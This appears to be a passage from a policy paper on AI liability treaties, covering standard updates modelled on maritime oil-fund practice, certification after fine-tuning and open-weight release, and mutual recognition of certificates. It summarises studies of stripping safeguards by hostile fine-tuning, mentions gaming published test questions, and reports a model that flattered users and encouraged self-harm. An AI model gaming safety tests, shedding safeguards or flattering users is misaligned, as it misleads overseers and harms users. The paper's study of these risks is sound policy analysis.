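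The drafters had tied that definition to article IX(e) of the 1960 version of SOLAS. In the 1974 version, which replaced it, article IX covers how countries sign and ratify and has no paragraph (e). IOPC Funds' *Replacement of instruments enumerated in Article 5.3 of the 1971 Fund Convention* (1998) still reprinted the old cross-reference. An AI treaty could end up with the same kind of broken reference if it defined important updates by a clause number in somebody else's standard.

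In October 1985 the Assembly got around the problem by reading its power to substitute a "new Convention" as covering amendments that governments had accepted by silence, provided that those amendments mattered for preventing oil pollution. This generous reading changed owners' rights to money without any country ratifying anything. No court examined the list in the *Rio Orinoco* case because the insurer decided not to sue.

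The table lists 16 additions and the dates when the rules were adopted, when they took effect at sea and when the fund began applying them to refunds. MARPOL is the main convention on pollution from ships.

| Safety rules | Adopted | In force | Counted for refunds from | Months after adoption | Months after entry into force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOLAS protocol | Feb 1978 | May 1981 | May 1982 | 50 | 12 |
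| MARPOL, with its protocol | Feb 1978 | Oct 1983 | Jul 1984 | 76 | 9 |
| SOLAS | Nov 1981 | Sep 1984 | May 1986 | 53 | 20 |
| SOLAS | Jun 1983 | Jul 1986 | May 1987 | 46 | 10 |
| MARPOL | Sep 1984 | Jan 1986 | Aug 1986 | 23 | 7 |
| SOLAS, distress radio | Nov 1988 | Feb 1992 | Feb 1992 | 39 | 0 |
| SOLAS | Apr 1989 | Feb 1992 | Apr 1992 | 36 | 2 |
| MARPOL | Jul 1991 | Apr 1993 | Oct 1993 | 27 | 6 |
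| MARPOL, double hulls | Mar 1992 | Jul 1993 | Apr 1994 | 25 | 9 |
| SOLAS | Dec 1992 | Oct 1994 | May 1995 | 29 | 7 |
| SOLAS, tanker surveys | May 1994 | Jan 1996 | May 1996 | 23 | 4 |
| SOLAS, navigation | May 1995 | Jan 1997 | May 1997 | 23 | 4 |
| SOLAS, safety management | May 1994 | Jul 1998 | May 1999 | 59 | 10 |
| SOLAS | Jun 1996 | Jul 1998 | May 1999 | 35 | 10 |
| SOLAS | Dec 1996 | Jul 1998 | May 1999 | 29 | 10 |
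| MARPOL | Sep 1997 | Feb 1999 | May 1999 | 19 | 3 |

On average, a rule began to count for refunds 37 months after its adoption. It took effect at sea after about 29 months, and the fund took another eight to count it.

The fund's part of the delay came mostly from its meeting schedule. The Assembly met once a year, usually in the autumn, and would not list an amendment until it knew the amendment would take effect. In October 1985 it agreed that the 1983 SOLAS amendments deserved listing, but it called a decision premature because governments had until 1 January 1986 to object. IOPC Funds' *Replacement of Instruments Enumerated in Article 5.3 of the Fund Convention* (1986) reports that nobody objected and that the amendments took effect in July 1986. The Assembly voted to list them that October, but it had to give six months' notice, so the listing took effect in May 1987.

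A conditional vote in 1985 to list the amendments from the day they took effect would have saved ten months. The Assembly voted in September 1990 to list the distress radio rules, well before they took effect, so there was no gap.

The additions of 1996 and 1997 followed the same pattern. In October 1994, the Assembly called that May's amendments important but said it was too early to list them. A year later it voted to list some of them, including new rules on surveys for tankers more than five years old, and the listed amendments counted under the treaty from May 1996. The Assembly also put off listing the May 1995 navigation amendments, which counted from May 1997.

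Important rules sometimes came too late to be worth adding to the treaty's list. In April 2001, after the *Erika* disaster, governments agreed to phase out single-hull tankers faster. The director thought this was important for preventing pollution but advised against listing it, because the 1971 convention was due to end in May 2002 and the change would not take effect until that September.

One advantage of the annual vote was that the Assembly used it to leave out amendments that had little to do with tanker accidents, such as rules on garbage and on reporting spills after they happen. A treaty that automatically adopted every new edition of an AI standard would include its paperwork requirements along with its safety tests.

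### Which version protects the developer

A treaty also needs a rule for models that are already in use when a new version of the safety standards takes effect. Suppose the port developer obtains a certificate under version 1 in March and releases its model. Version 2, which requires long unattended runs, takes effect the following January. The developer never recertifies the model, and the accident happens in April or September of that year. The table assumes strict liability with a $600 million cap for certified developers.

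| Version that counts | Developer owes after an accident in April | Developer owes after an accident in September |
|---|---|---|
| In force at release | $600m | $600m |
| In force at the time of harm | $3bn | $3bn |
| Version 1 for six more months, then version 2 | $600m | $3bn |

SOLAS uses the release rule for the structure of ships. Unless an amendment provides otherwise, changes to the structural requirements apply only to ships whose construction starts after the amendment takes effect. This makes sense for a hull, which an owner can hardly rebuild every few years, but a developer can retest a model or restrict its agents at any time. The release rule would also encourage developers to rush out a model just before the standards become stricter, and then keep it in service.

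If protection from liability depends on the version of the standards in force when the harm occurs, developers have a reason to follow new versions closely. But a careful developer could lose its protection as soon as a new version takes effect, because no certifier is free to recheck its model. If 30 models hold certificates and certifiers can recheck a total of four a month, six models would still be waiting after six months.

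A deadline avoids most of this, and shipping offers examples. *Upcoming IMO requirements entering into force in 2026* (2025), from the Polish classification society Polski Rejestr Statków, describes a new SOLAS ban on a group of chemicals in fire-fighting foam. New ships must comply from delivery, and existing ships by their first survey after 1 January 2026. New rules on solid bulk cargoes become compulsory in January 2027, but UK P&I Club's *IMO regulatory update 2026* notes that governments may apply them voluntarily a year earlier. Under article 5(5) of the 1971 oil fund convention, a ship that met a newer rule counted as meeting the older one it replaced. Without such a clause, a developer that moved early to version 2 of a standard could lose protection because it had dropped an obsolete test.

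The deadline should be short. If version 2 would cut a model's risk of a $10 billion disaster from 1 percent a year to 0.4 percent, each year under version 1 adds $60 million of expected harm per model. A six-month deadline would add $30 million, and a delay as long as the oil fund's average would add $185 million. Each new version also requires a round of testing, so certifiers would be testing constantly if the committee published one every two months. The committee could require recertification only for changes that affect the risk of serious harm, much as the fund's Assembly listed only important amendments.

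The treaty also has to set a date for the harm. In the port case, cargo stood still for nine days, and a new version of the standard might take effect on the fifth day. The oil fund convention treated a series of events as one incident that happened on the date of the first event, and an AI treaty could copy this wording.

### Insurance, evidence and access to the text

Insurers need to know which version of the standards will apply before they set a price. Suppose an insurer covers the port developer for up to $2 billion, and an accident causing at least that much damage has a 1 percent chance each year. The expected payout is $6 million with the $600 million cap and $20 million without it. If the cap unexpectedly lapses halfway through a one-year policy, the expected payout is $13 million, more than twice what the insurer planned for. A new version could instead take effect for liability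 at the next policy renewal, or after enough notice for the insurer to adjust the premium.

A new version can also be evidence while the old certificate is still valid. If the committee publishes version 2 in October and explains that port agents fail on long runs, the claimants in B can argue that the developer knew of the danger from then on. Courts may accept this argument even if the new version was not yet binding. In the PS752 case, the Ontario courts judged the airline partly by a non-binding ICAO manual.

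A version of the standard published after the accident is harder to deal with. American federal courts do not let claimants prove negligence by showing that the defendant improved its product after an injury, because that might discourage improvements. A treaty could apply the same rule to new versions of a standard. Otherwise, developers' engineers on the standards committee would have a reason to delay a better test while their company was being sued over a model that had not undergone it. Claimants could still use research from before the accident that showed the danger.

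Victims also need to be able to read the standard that limits their claims. ISO sells its standards, so a haulier in D might have to pay to learn why she can recover only a fifth of her loss. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about toy safety that harmonised standards are part of EU law and that the public interest in access to them overrides the reasons for keeping them private. A treaty body could buy the right to publish an AI standard free of charge, or write its own. It would also have to keep old versions online, because courts may need them years after the publisher has withdrawn them.

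The treaty body could publish the requirement and the pass mark but not the test questions, because developers could train a model on published questions and make it look safer than it is. It could give claimants' experts the questions under a confidentiality order.

### A clause and its weakness

A clause based on these procedures could read: "A certificate protects a developer if the model met the version of the standard in force when the harm began, or a later one. A new version takes effect six months after adoption unless one third of the parties object. Certificates under the previous version remain valid for six more months, or longer if the developer applied for a new certificate in time and the certifier has not yet decided."

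The clause is close to what the 1971 drafters intended for important amendments, but without the annual vote the fund ended up needing. As under SOLAS, other countries should not have to honour certificates issued under an older version that an objecting government has kept. The clause would also apply to looser versions, so the haulier in B could still lose most of her claim without a vote in her parliament. Drafters could reduce this risk by requiring express approval for any version that removes a test, though committees would argue about whether a replacement test was weaker.

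The main weakness is that the committee would first have to notice a problem and agree on a better test, and the old certificates would then remain valid for another year. The standard could instead set general goals and leave the methods to certifiers. In May 2026 IMO adopted a goal-based code for autonomous ships, according to DNV's *IMO MSC 111* (2026), but the code is not mandatory. The drawback of general goals is that a court can check whether a developer ran a 72-hour test much more easily than whether it achieved "safe unattended operation".

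A treaty's safety tests will probably lag behind the newest models whatever the update procedure, so a certificate's legal effect matters more than how quickly the tests are updated. If a certificate only creates a presumption that the developer took care, claimants can use a newly discovered danger to rebut it. But if it caps liability unless the developer was reckless, a developer that carelessly overlooked the danger pays no more than the cap until the certificate expires.

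## Whether protection survives fine-tuning and open release

Even under an up-to-date standard, a certificate describes one model in one configuration. The configuration includes the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), the filters around it, the tools it can use and how long it runs without supervision. Any of these can change after the test, so a treaty has to specify whether the liability cap still applies to the changed model.

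### Who can see a change and who can undo it

Most changes come from the developer, which knows what it changed and can reverse it. After OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model in April 2025, outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which had more than 3 million downloads a month from one website. OpenAI could stop offering that model but could not recall the downloaded copies.

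When customers fine-tune a model on the developer's servers, the developer still holds the weights, so it can inspect the training data or close the account. Adding tools or letting agents run longer doesn't change the weights, so a certifier that compared the model deployed in the port with the one it had tested would find them identical.

| Change after certification | Who can observe the result | Who can withdraw it |
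|---|---|---|
| Developer's update | The developer, and the certifier if the developer must report updates | The developer |
| Customer's fine-tuning on the developer's servers | The customer and the developer | Either |
| New tools or longer unattended runs | The customer; the developer sees only what reaches its servers | The customer, or the developer by cutting off access |
| Publication of the weights | Whoever runs each copy | Nobody, for all copies at once |

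In their joint *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.ai advise developers to retest a model whenever they materially change its training data, training methods, architecture, tools, abilities as an agent or form of release. Under this advice, publishing a model is a reason to retest it even if its weights stay the same. They also point out that a fix for a published model reaches only the users who choose to install it.

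### How long safeguards last

In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested how well 21 open-weight models kept refusing harmful requests after nine kinds of modification. For each kind, they searched for the most damaging version that let the model keep at least 90 percent of its score on a general knowledge test. They rated answers to harmful requests from 0 (no help) to 1 (specific and convincing help). Every model scored above 0.74 after at least one modification.

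Safeguards also erode when nobody intends it. In a study of answers to harmful requests, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, averaged 0.85 after deliberate attacks and 0.35 after fine-tuning on harmless data. The study did not test whether agents ask before changing records, but a firm that fine-tuned the port agents on ordinary shipping data could plausibly make them less likely to ask.

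Researchers had trained five of the 21 models to resist modification. One of these defences lowered the worst score by 0.12, but the model was already much less useful before any attack, with its knowledge score down from about 45 percent to 18 percent. Most of the models were far smaller than frontier models. Two larger ones did no better, although Hossain and colleagues tested them less thoroughly.

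Researchers who propose such defences often report that the defences withstand thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning, where a step is one small adjustment of the weights. According to Casper and colleagues, outside testers have found that the best defences last only several hundred steps. *TamperBench* and *A Few Steps Further* (2026), which re-examined six defences, suggest that this is because whoever holds the weights decides how hard and how long to attack, so a defence can pass a short test and fail a longer one.

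Leaving dangerous material out of the training data works better. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes models trained without much of the text related to biological threats. They resisted up to 10,000 steps of hostile fine-tuning on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words), and harmless fine-tuning did not bring the knowledge back. But Casper and colleagues note that such a model could still answer questions about biological threats if given a relevant textbook or paper with the question. Certifiers who rely on a model's lack of knowledge would therefore need to consider whether users can connect it to a search tool.

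Filtering training data also works better against some dangers than others. Hacking and defending a network require much of the same knowledge, so a developer can hardly remove what attackers need and keep what defenders need. OpenAI's attempt to filter the training data of gpt-oss had little effect, and Casper and colleagues think the results may depend on how developers filter. For an accident like the one in the ports, there is no dangerous text to remove.

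### What official testers have checked

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body, tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 after its weights appeared in June 2026. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), it was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. It refused most openly malicious requests about cyberattacks but never refused to work on ten tasks that involved developing attacks on software. CAISI did not test a version without the built-in safeguards, and it described its misuse results as a lower bound because people who run the model on their own computers can remove them.

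Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The British and American institutes published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July. In one of ten attempts, the model completed a simulated attack on a small company network with no active defenders. Its safeguards did not prevent it from attempting such attacks. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Moonshot has since released the weights.

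The institutes ran only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. A treaty would have to give certifiers more time and access than the institutes had. Even the basic audit that Brundage and colleagues describe would probably take longer than the eleven days Moonshot planned to leave between launch and publication.

### Who answers for a modified model

In its July 2025 guidelines on the AI Act, the European Commission (2025) counts everything a provider does to its own model after the main training run starts as development of the same model. This keeps the provider's safety duties in place for as long as the model is in use. In a liability treaty, the same definition could have the opposite effect, because a certificate for "the model" would cover versions that no certifier had seen.

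If another company modifies the model, it becomes the provider of the modified version only if the change is significant. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* gives an indicative test, which is whether the modification used more than one third of the computation that trained the original. If the modifier cannot know or estimate that figure, the threshold for the most capable models is one third of 10²⁵ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. A company above the threshold takes on the duties of a provider, but it has to document only the modification. The guidelines are not legally binding, although the Commission will follow them in enforcing the Act.

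The Commission reasoned that the original provider cannot foresee how such a large modification will change the risk. It also acknowledged that few modifications currently reach the threshold. Modifications that remove safeguards fall far below it. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. Training a model with a trillion parameters on 300 million tokens, the most that *Deep Ignorance* used in an attack, would therefore take about 1.8 × 10²¹ operations, less than 1/1,800 of the threshold. A treaty that copied the test would treat a model stripped of its safeguards as the same model that the certifier approved.

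Product law has long had a doctrine of substantial modification, and the Commission cites EU guidance that a product may count as new after "important changes or overhauls". Under the revised Product Liability Directive, a company that substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it is liable as if it had made the product, unless it proves that the defect lies in a part the modification did not affect. This exception works for a car with new brakes and a faulty airbag, but it is harder to apply to a model because fine-tuning can change behaviour in areas unrelated to the new training data. The directive also excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so some developers who publish weights would not be liable under it.

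American courts disagree about whether a manufacturer is liable for harm caused by modifications it could have foreseen. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), a plastics factory had cut a hole in the safety gate of a moulding machine, and a young worker's hand was injured when it went through the hole. New York's highest court held that the manufacturer was not liable, even if it could have foreseen the modification. Courts in some other states hold manufacturers liable for foreseeable modifications.

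The Future of Life Institute sides with those states in its model bill, which makes frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm. A developer that publishes weights would be liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from any use of them, or from any model derived from them, within five years of release. After studies such as *TamperBench*, a developer could hardly claim it did not foresee the removal of its safeguards. The bill's general rule also covers developers that release weights, but it has no time limit. A court would have to decide whether the five-year clause limits these developers' liability or only adds to it.

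The bill makes the frontier developers in a model's "chain of development" jointly liable, and one that pays the victims can recover part of the money from the others. Suppose one frontier developer publishes a model, a second substantially improves it, and the second pays for $3 billion of harm that the improved version causes. If a court found that the first had caused a quarter of the harm, the second could recover $750 million from it.

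Small modifiers fall outside this chain because they use less training computation than the bill's threshold. Tsalidis presents this narrow scope as protection for start-ups, universities and ordinary software developers. But a small firm that carelessly removed a safeguard would also owe nothing under the bill, although victims could still sue it for negligence. The developer that published the weights could not use the bill to recover any of its payment from that firm.

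### Four rules for the same accident

Suppose the port developer publishes the weights of its certified model. A software firm in country E, with $50 million in assets, fine-tunes the model on shipping records and sells the resulting agents to the ports in B, C and D. The fine-tuning makes the agents less likely to ask before overwriting records, and the same $3 billion loss follows. The treaty makes both companies strictly liable for the whole loss. It caps a certified developer's liability at $600 million, but the firm in E has no certificate.

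Unless a rule makes the original developer liable for modified versions, the victims would share the $50 million, less than 2 cents on the dollar. Under such a rule, their compensation would depend on whether the developer keeps its liability cap.

| Treaty rule | Does the developer keep its cap? | Developer pays | Victims receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection ends at any change | No | $2bn | $2.05bn |
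| Protection ends at a material change, measured by the EU's one-third test | Yes | $0.6bn | $0.65bn |
| Protection ends at a material change, measured by behaviour | No | $2bn | $2.05bn |
| Protection covers only tested configurations | No | $2bn | $2.05bn |
| Open release needs its own certificate, and the developer has one | Yes | $0.6bn | $0.65bn |
| Open release needs its own certificate, and the developer has none | No | $2bn | $2.05bn |

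Ending protection at any change is the easiest rule to apply, because a court can check whether two sets of weights are identical. But a developer that repaired a fault would lose its liability cap until a certifier had tested the repair, so it might leave the fault in place. Drafters could let developers add safeguards immediately and have them tested afterwards, much as American drug companies can strengthen warnings before regulators approve the change. The treaty should also state that changing one copy does not affect the protection of unmodified copies. Otherwise a stranger could cancel a developer's cap by modifying a copy.

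A rule based on material change depends on how the treaty measures change. The computation used in fine-tuning is easy to measure but is weak evidence about safety. Behaviour matters more, but the parties would argue about it after every accident. One solution is to repeat the certifier's tests on the modified model. If the original port agents stopped in 996 of 1,000 runs and the version from E stops in only 940, the change is material. This would work only if the treaty required companies that sell modified agents to keep a copy of each version.

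Limiting protection to tested configurations best fits the evidence on testing, since a certificate would then protect only what the certifier examined. The certificate could list several configurations, such as runs of up to 72 hours with access to a shared database. The EU AI Act offers a precedent. Under the Act, high-risk systems that continue to learn after release do not need a new assessment for changes that the provider described in advance and that were part of the first assessment. Drafters would also have to decide who must prove which configuration was running. The developer should bear that burden when it hosts the model and keeps the logs.

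This rule would leave open-weight developers with little protection, because most users choose their own settings. A separate certificate for open release would address this. The certifier would remove the model's safeguards, train it further as a determined attacker might, and then test what it can do. If it still could not give serious help with a biological weapon, for example, the cap could still apply after later modifications. Tse and colleagues support the principle behind this test. They would judge an open model by what a well-resourced modifier could get it to do, and set a stricter limit on its dangerous abilities than for a model behind the developer's own controls.

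Such tests are possible but rare. Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported hostile fine-tuning tests before release. Even a careful test would be limited by the certifier's methods and budget, and someone may find a better method two years later. The certificate would therefore need an expiry date, though copies of the model would remain in use after that date.

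The open-release certificate is also a poor guide to accidents. The port agents overwrote records because they had access to a database and did not ask first, and almost any capable agent without safeguards could do the same. If the certifier failed models for this risk, practically no useful agent would pass. If it ignored the risk, the cap would limit the developer's liability for a harm that nobody had tested for. The treaty could avoid this by applying the cap only to the kinds of harm that the certifier examined. The developer in the port case would then owe the full $3 billion, even if its model had an open-release certificate covering biological weapons risks.

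This may seem harsh on a developer that did not choose the shipping data or sell the agents. The treaty could let the developer recover its payment from the firm in E, and that right would be worth more if sellers of modified agents had to carry insurance. With $500 million of cover in E, the victims would receive $2.55 billion. Even then, the developer would pay less only if its share of the debt fell, because it currently pays everything it has.

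### Would strict rules end open release?

A developer that publishes weights gives up control over a model and usually earns nothing directly from the copies. If each release had a 0.4 percent chance of causing a $10 billion disaster, a developer able to pay in full would face an expected liability of $40 million per release without a cap and $2.4 million with a $600 million cap. A company that sells access can add the difference to its prices, but one that gives its model away cannot. Insurers would also find the risk hard to price, because it depends on what other people do with the model.

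Losing open models would also harm safety. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran et al., 2025), the report of a meeting of more than 45 experts, argues that openness allows independent scrutiny and lets many people develop protections. It cites a view common among security professionals that publishing security tools helps defenders more than attackers. Researchers could run the tests in *TamperBench* only because they could modify the models. Open weights also let a hospital keep patient data on its own machines and let developers adapt models to languages that large companies neglect.

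A cap moves the expected $37.6 million difference to the victims rather than removing it. If open release benefits the public, there is a good case for a public subsidy, but no obvious reason why hauliers in country D should provide it. Governments could pay part of the insurance premium or compensate victims from a shared fund, as some do for nuclear accidents. The subsidy would then be visible, and parliaments could decide its size.

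The rules would also affect few models if the treaty covered only frontier ones. Tse and colleagues would apply lighter checks to open models well below the frontier. Developers of the most capable models have options between keeping the weights private and publishing them immediately. Z.ai, for example, first let selected security partners test GLM-5.3, then gave wider access through its own servers, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations.

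This reply does not fully answer the objection. Some developers would probably stop publishing their best models, and the safety benefit would be small if an equally capable model were already available to download. Tse and colleagues recommend comparing each release with what people can already obtain, but they warn that many small increases in risk can add up to a large one. A certifier that considered only the risk added by each new model could approve every release without judging the total.

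Access for approved researchers would preserve much of the independent testing. It would not help a hospital that wants to run the model on its own machines, unless the developer gave it the weights under contract and remained liable for what happened there.

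## Whether the link would bring developers and states under common rules

Rules for modified models, like the rest of the link, work only if governments join the treaty and their courts accept the same certificates. Supporters hope the link itself will encourage this, because developers would want the protection and would press governments to provide it.

### The argument, step by step

A developer that sells its model around the world could be sued in every country where the model causes harm, under different law in each. A certificate that limits its liability in many courts at once is valuable to it. To get that protection, the developer lobbies its own government and its main customers' governments to join the treaty. The developer and its competitors then all have to meet the treaty's minimum safety standard.

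The first step assumes that developers have reason to fear foreign courts. A foreign judgment matters to a developer only if claimants can collect on it. The Hague Judgments Convention of 2019 requires its members to enforce many of each other's civil judgments. The EU and the UK are members, but the United States has signed but not ratified it. For harm outside a contract, the convention mainly covers death, physical injury and damage to tangible property, and only if the conduct that directly caused the harm took place in the country that issued the judgment. A judgment from C over delayed cargo would probably not qualify. American state courts often enforce foreign money judgments under their own laws, so a developer based in the United States still has some exposure.

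The port case suggests that developers and governments do not want the same countries to join, though the lobbying step assumes they do. The table assumes that under present law victims must prove fault, which only the claimants in B can do, and that any judgments they win are enforceable. Countries that join replace the fault requirement with strict liability and a $600 million cap for certified developers, and claimants in each of these countries receive their proportionate share of the cap.

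| Countries that join | B receives | C receives | D receives | Certified developer pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1.6bn | $0 | $0 | $1.6bn |
| C and D | $1.6bn | $0.2bn | $0.08bn | $1.88bn |
| B | $0.32bn | $0 | $0 | $0.32bn |
| B, C and D | $0.32bn | $0.2bn | $0.08bn | $0.6bn |

The developer would lobby hardest for B to join, but B has the least reason to join because its claimants would give up $1.28 billion. C and D would gain from the treaty even if it made no model safer, and the developer would prefer them to stay out. If the treaty let claimants recover more than the cap by proving negligence, as the Basel Protocol does, B would lose nothing, but the developer would pay $1.88 billion and have no reason to support the treaty.

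Both sides can gain only if the treaty makes accidents rarer or lawsuits cheaper. B's government might accept less compensation in exchange for fewer port shutdowns, but only if it believed the standard worked. The argument that the link would attract members therefore depends on the quality of the tests, which is its weakest point.

The value of a certificate also depends on which countries have already joined. If only C and D are members, certification saves the developer $120 million after the accident, since it would otherwise pay out its entire $2 billion. If B joins too, certification saves $1.4 billion. A treaty that started with a few small countries would give developers almost no reason to seek certificates. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024) proposes starting a protocol on AI safety with a core group of countries and later extending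 it to all. For a liability treaty, that group would have to include the countries where developers face the largest enforceable claims.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

A common minimum might also come from trade rules. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries that had written the international standards into their law and could reliably enforce them. National regulators would license AI companies, large data centres and the development of models above a suggested computing threshold of 10²⁴ operations.

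Member countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries advanced chips. The organisation could also make these bans a condition of certification. Governments usually need political will to punish a country that breaks a treaty, but here punishment would be the default and they would need political will to withhold it. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the arrangement could collapse if one important market left, and they expect import rules to be harder to apply to software than to physical goods.

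One reason to certify countries is to keep the methods for building models secret. International inspectors who examined the leading laboratories closely enough to judge their safety would probably learn those methods. Under the proposal, each laboratory's home regulator would inspect it instead. Countries without the necessary experts could ask the organisation to monitor their companies.

| | Certifying the developer or its model | Certifying the country's oversight |
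|---|---|---|
| What the certifier examines | Test results and company records | Laws, and the regulator's ability to enforce them |
| Who sees the developer's secrets | The certifier | Mainly the home regulator |
| What a court learns about the model | How it performed in tests | That a competent regulator licensed it |
| Who is affected if the certificate is withdrawn | One developer | Every developer in the country |

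Trager and colleagues describe their plan as extending standards, licensing and liability worldwide, but they leave the liability rules to national legislators, whose regulators could then harmonise them. Adding a liability cap would require a clause such as "A licence issued by a certified country limits the developer's liability in the courts of every member." If country A's regulator then made a mistake, victims in country B would bear any losses above the cap, even though their government does not control that regulator.

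The clause would also make it harder to decertify a country. If the organisation found a country's oversight inadequate, all of that country's developers would lose their liability caps at once, and its government would fight the decision on behalf of the whole industry. The organisation could soften this by letting existing licences count for six more months, but claimants would then bear the risk from models the organisation already distrusted.

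In return, the cap would give companies in A a reason to support certification even if few other countries banned uncertified AI. Where an import ban works, a cap adds little, because the ban applies before anyone is hurt and affects even developers with no assets abroad, whom foreign judgments can't reach. Trager and colleagues cite a study of international treaties which found that those with a trade component were much more likely to achieve their intended effects.

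### How shipping dealt with lax registries

Shipping already relies on mutual recognition, meaning that each country accepts the others' safety certificates in place of its own. A ship's flag state, the country where it is registered, issues the certificates or authorises a classification society to do so. Under the SOLAS convention, other governments must accept them unless there are clear grounds to believe that the ship's condition does not match them.

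Shipowners can choose which country's flag their ships fly, and many registries accept foreign owners. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands together register more than 40 percent of the world's tonnage. Some registries attracted owners with low fees and light inspection. In 1986 governments adopted a UN convention to require a closer connection between a ship and its flag state, but it never took effect.

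Port inspections achieved more. The European ports that inspect foreign ships under the 1982 agreement place flag states on a white, grey or black list, based largely on how often inspectors detain their ships. Ships from poorly performing flags face more inspections, and the ports can ban a ship after repeated detentions. Malta, where the Erika was registered, was on the black list in the early 2000s but had moved to the white list by the end of the decade. Several other large open registries are on the white list, so a registry can compete for foreign owners without being lax.

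Ports can inspect only the ships that visit them. In recent years, tankers carrying sanctioned Russian oil have switched between small registries, and some have sailed under flags they had no right to fly. An AI developer that sold nothing directly in B could similarly escape B's checks, even if a company in E used its model to build agents for B's ports. B would therefore have to test the agents its ports buy, whoever sells them.

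### How aviation audits governments

Under article 33 of the Chicago Convention, countries must recognise each other's aircraft and crew certificates if the requirements for issuing them meet ICAO's minimum standards. According to Trager and colleagues, Chinese aviation law repeats this condition. ICAO has audited governments' safety oversight since 1999 and publishes the results. The average country satisfies a little under 70 percent of the audit's requirements, so a certificate may come from a government with serious gaps in its oversight.

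ICAO cannot ground an airline, but national regulators can act on similar concerns. In May 2021 the FAA downgraded its rating of Mexico's aviation authority, which stopped Mexican airlines from adding flights to the United States. The FAA restored the rating in September 2023. Some governments need help more than pressure. After an audit of Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained its officials on site, and ICAO considered the main safety concern resolved.

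Foreign regulators have overruled the FAA too. China grounded the Boeing 737 MAX the day after the Ethiopian Airlines crash in March 2019, European regulators followed a day later, and the FAA acted the day after that. If a treaty had required every country to honour the American certificate until the Americans withdrew it, the plane would have kept flying for longer in the countries that grounded it first.

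These cases support the idea that common rules can spread when access to large markets depends on them. They are weaker evidence for a liability link, because Mexico's airlines wanted access to American airports and were not offered lower damages. The closest evidence on liability is the oil fund's small refund for shipowners.

### A state that did its duty: the seabed opinion

Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a company can mine the deep seabed beyond national waters only if a member country sponsors it. Nauru, a Pacific island state that planned to sponsor a mining company, feared that an accident could cost more than it could afford. At Nauru's suggestion, the International Seabed Authority asked judges of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea what a sponsoring country would owe.

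In an advisory opinion of February 2011, the judges held that a sponsoring country does not have to guarantee that the company obeys the rules. It must adopt and enforce laws and administrative measures that are reasonably appropriate for securing compliance. A country that has done this is not liable for damage the company causes. If it has not, it is liable only for damage that claimants can prove resulted from its failure.

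The company remains liable for damage from its own wrongful acts, so the country's compliance does not reduce what victims can claim from the company. But if the company cannot pay in full and the country met its obligations, nobody covers the rest. The judges recognised this gap and suggested that the Authority consider a trust fund.

The judges also refused to set lower general duties for developing countries. Companies might otherwise set up in places with lighter rules, which the judges called sponsoring states "of convenience". The refusal was hard on Nauru, which had asked partly because it was poor, but a lower standard there would have attracted companies looking for one.

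An AI treaty could include this rule: "A country is liable for harm caused by its developers to the extent that its failure to supervise them contributed to the harm." In the port case, the developer would still owe the full $3 billion but pay only $2 billion. If A had never checked the developer's tests, and the claimants proved that a check would have prevented the accident, A would have to cover the missing $1 billion. This rule would give A's government a financial reason to regulate well. A cap for developers gives it no such reason, and the nuclear treaties' condition on countries gives a much weaker one.

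Governments with frontier laboratories would probably resist such a rule for the same reason. The opinion is also not binding, and no sponsoring country appears to have faced a damages claim under it.

### When the most lenient country's certificates count everywhere

Suppose A's regulator requires long unattended runs, which cost a developer $30 million, and the regulator in a small country, F, does not. If every member must accept F's certificates, developers will get their certificates in F. A shipowner can change a ship's flag with some paperwork, and a developer might need only a subsidiary in F to certify a model there. F would earn the fees, while most of the victims of a bad certificate would live elsewhere. Private certifiers also compete for clients, but a government can revoke their licences. No government has that power over F.

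Countries could review each other's certifiers. Trager and colleagues report that under the International Electrotechnical Commission's schemes for electrical products, certification bodies review one another and countries may not repeat their tests. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering, checks countries' laws, assesses whether each country achieves eleven practical outcomes, and publishes lists of weak performers.

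The EU tried a stronger form of review after the PIP scandal. Approval from a notified body in one member country counted in all of them. From 2013, teams from the European Commission and other member countries jointly assessed these bodies, and the number approving medical devices fell from roughly 80 to fewer than 60. The method worked among countries that shared laws and a court. Joint review would be harder for AI, because American reviewers would have to let Chinese experts examine their work on frontier models, and vice versa.

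If there were a single international certifier, developers could not seek certification elsewhere. Cass-Beggs and colleagues propose an agency to set standards and monitor compliance, with a separate body to settle disputes. But if the agency tested models itself, it would need access to secrets that governments want to protect, and a mistake in its tests would affect every country.

The right to refuse recognition has the best record, in both shipping and aviation, but developers want certainty. If B could refuse the port developer's certificate after the accident, the cap would not protect the developer there, and B would have a $1.28 billion incentive to refuse. Barring B from ever refusing would force it to accept F's certificates whatever it learned about them.

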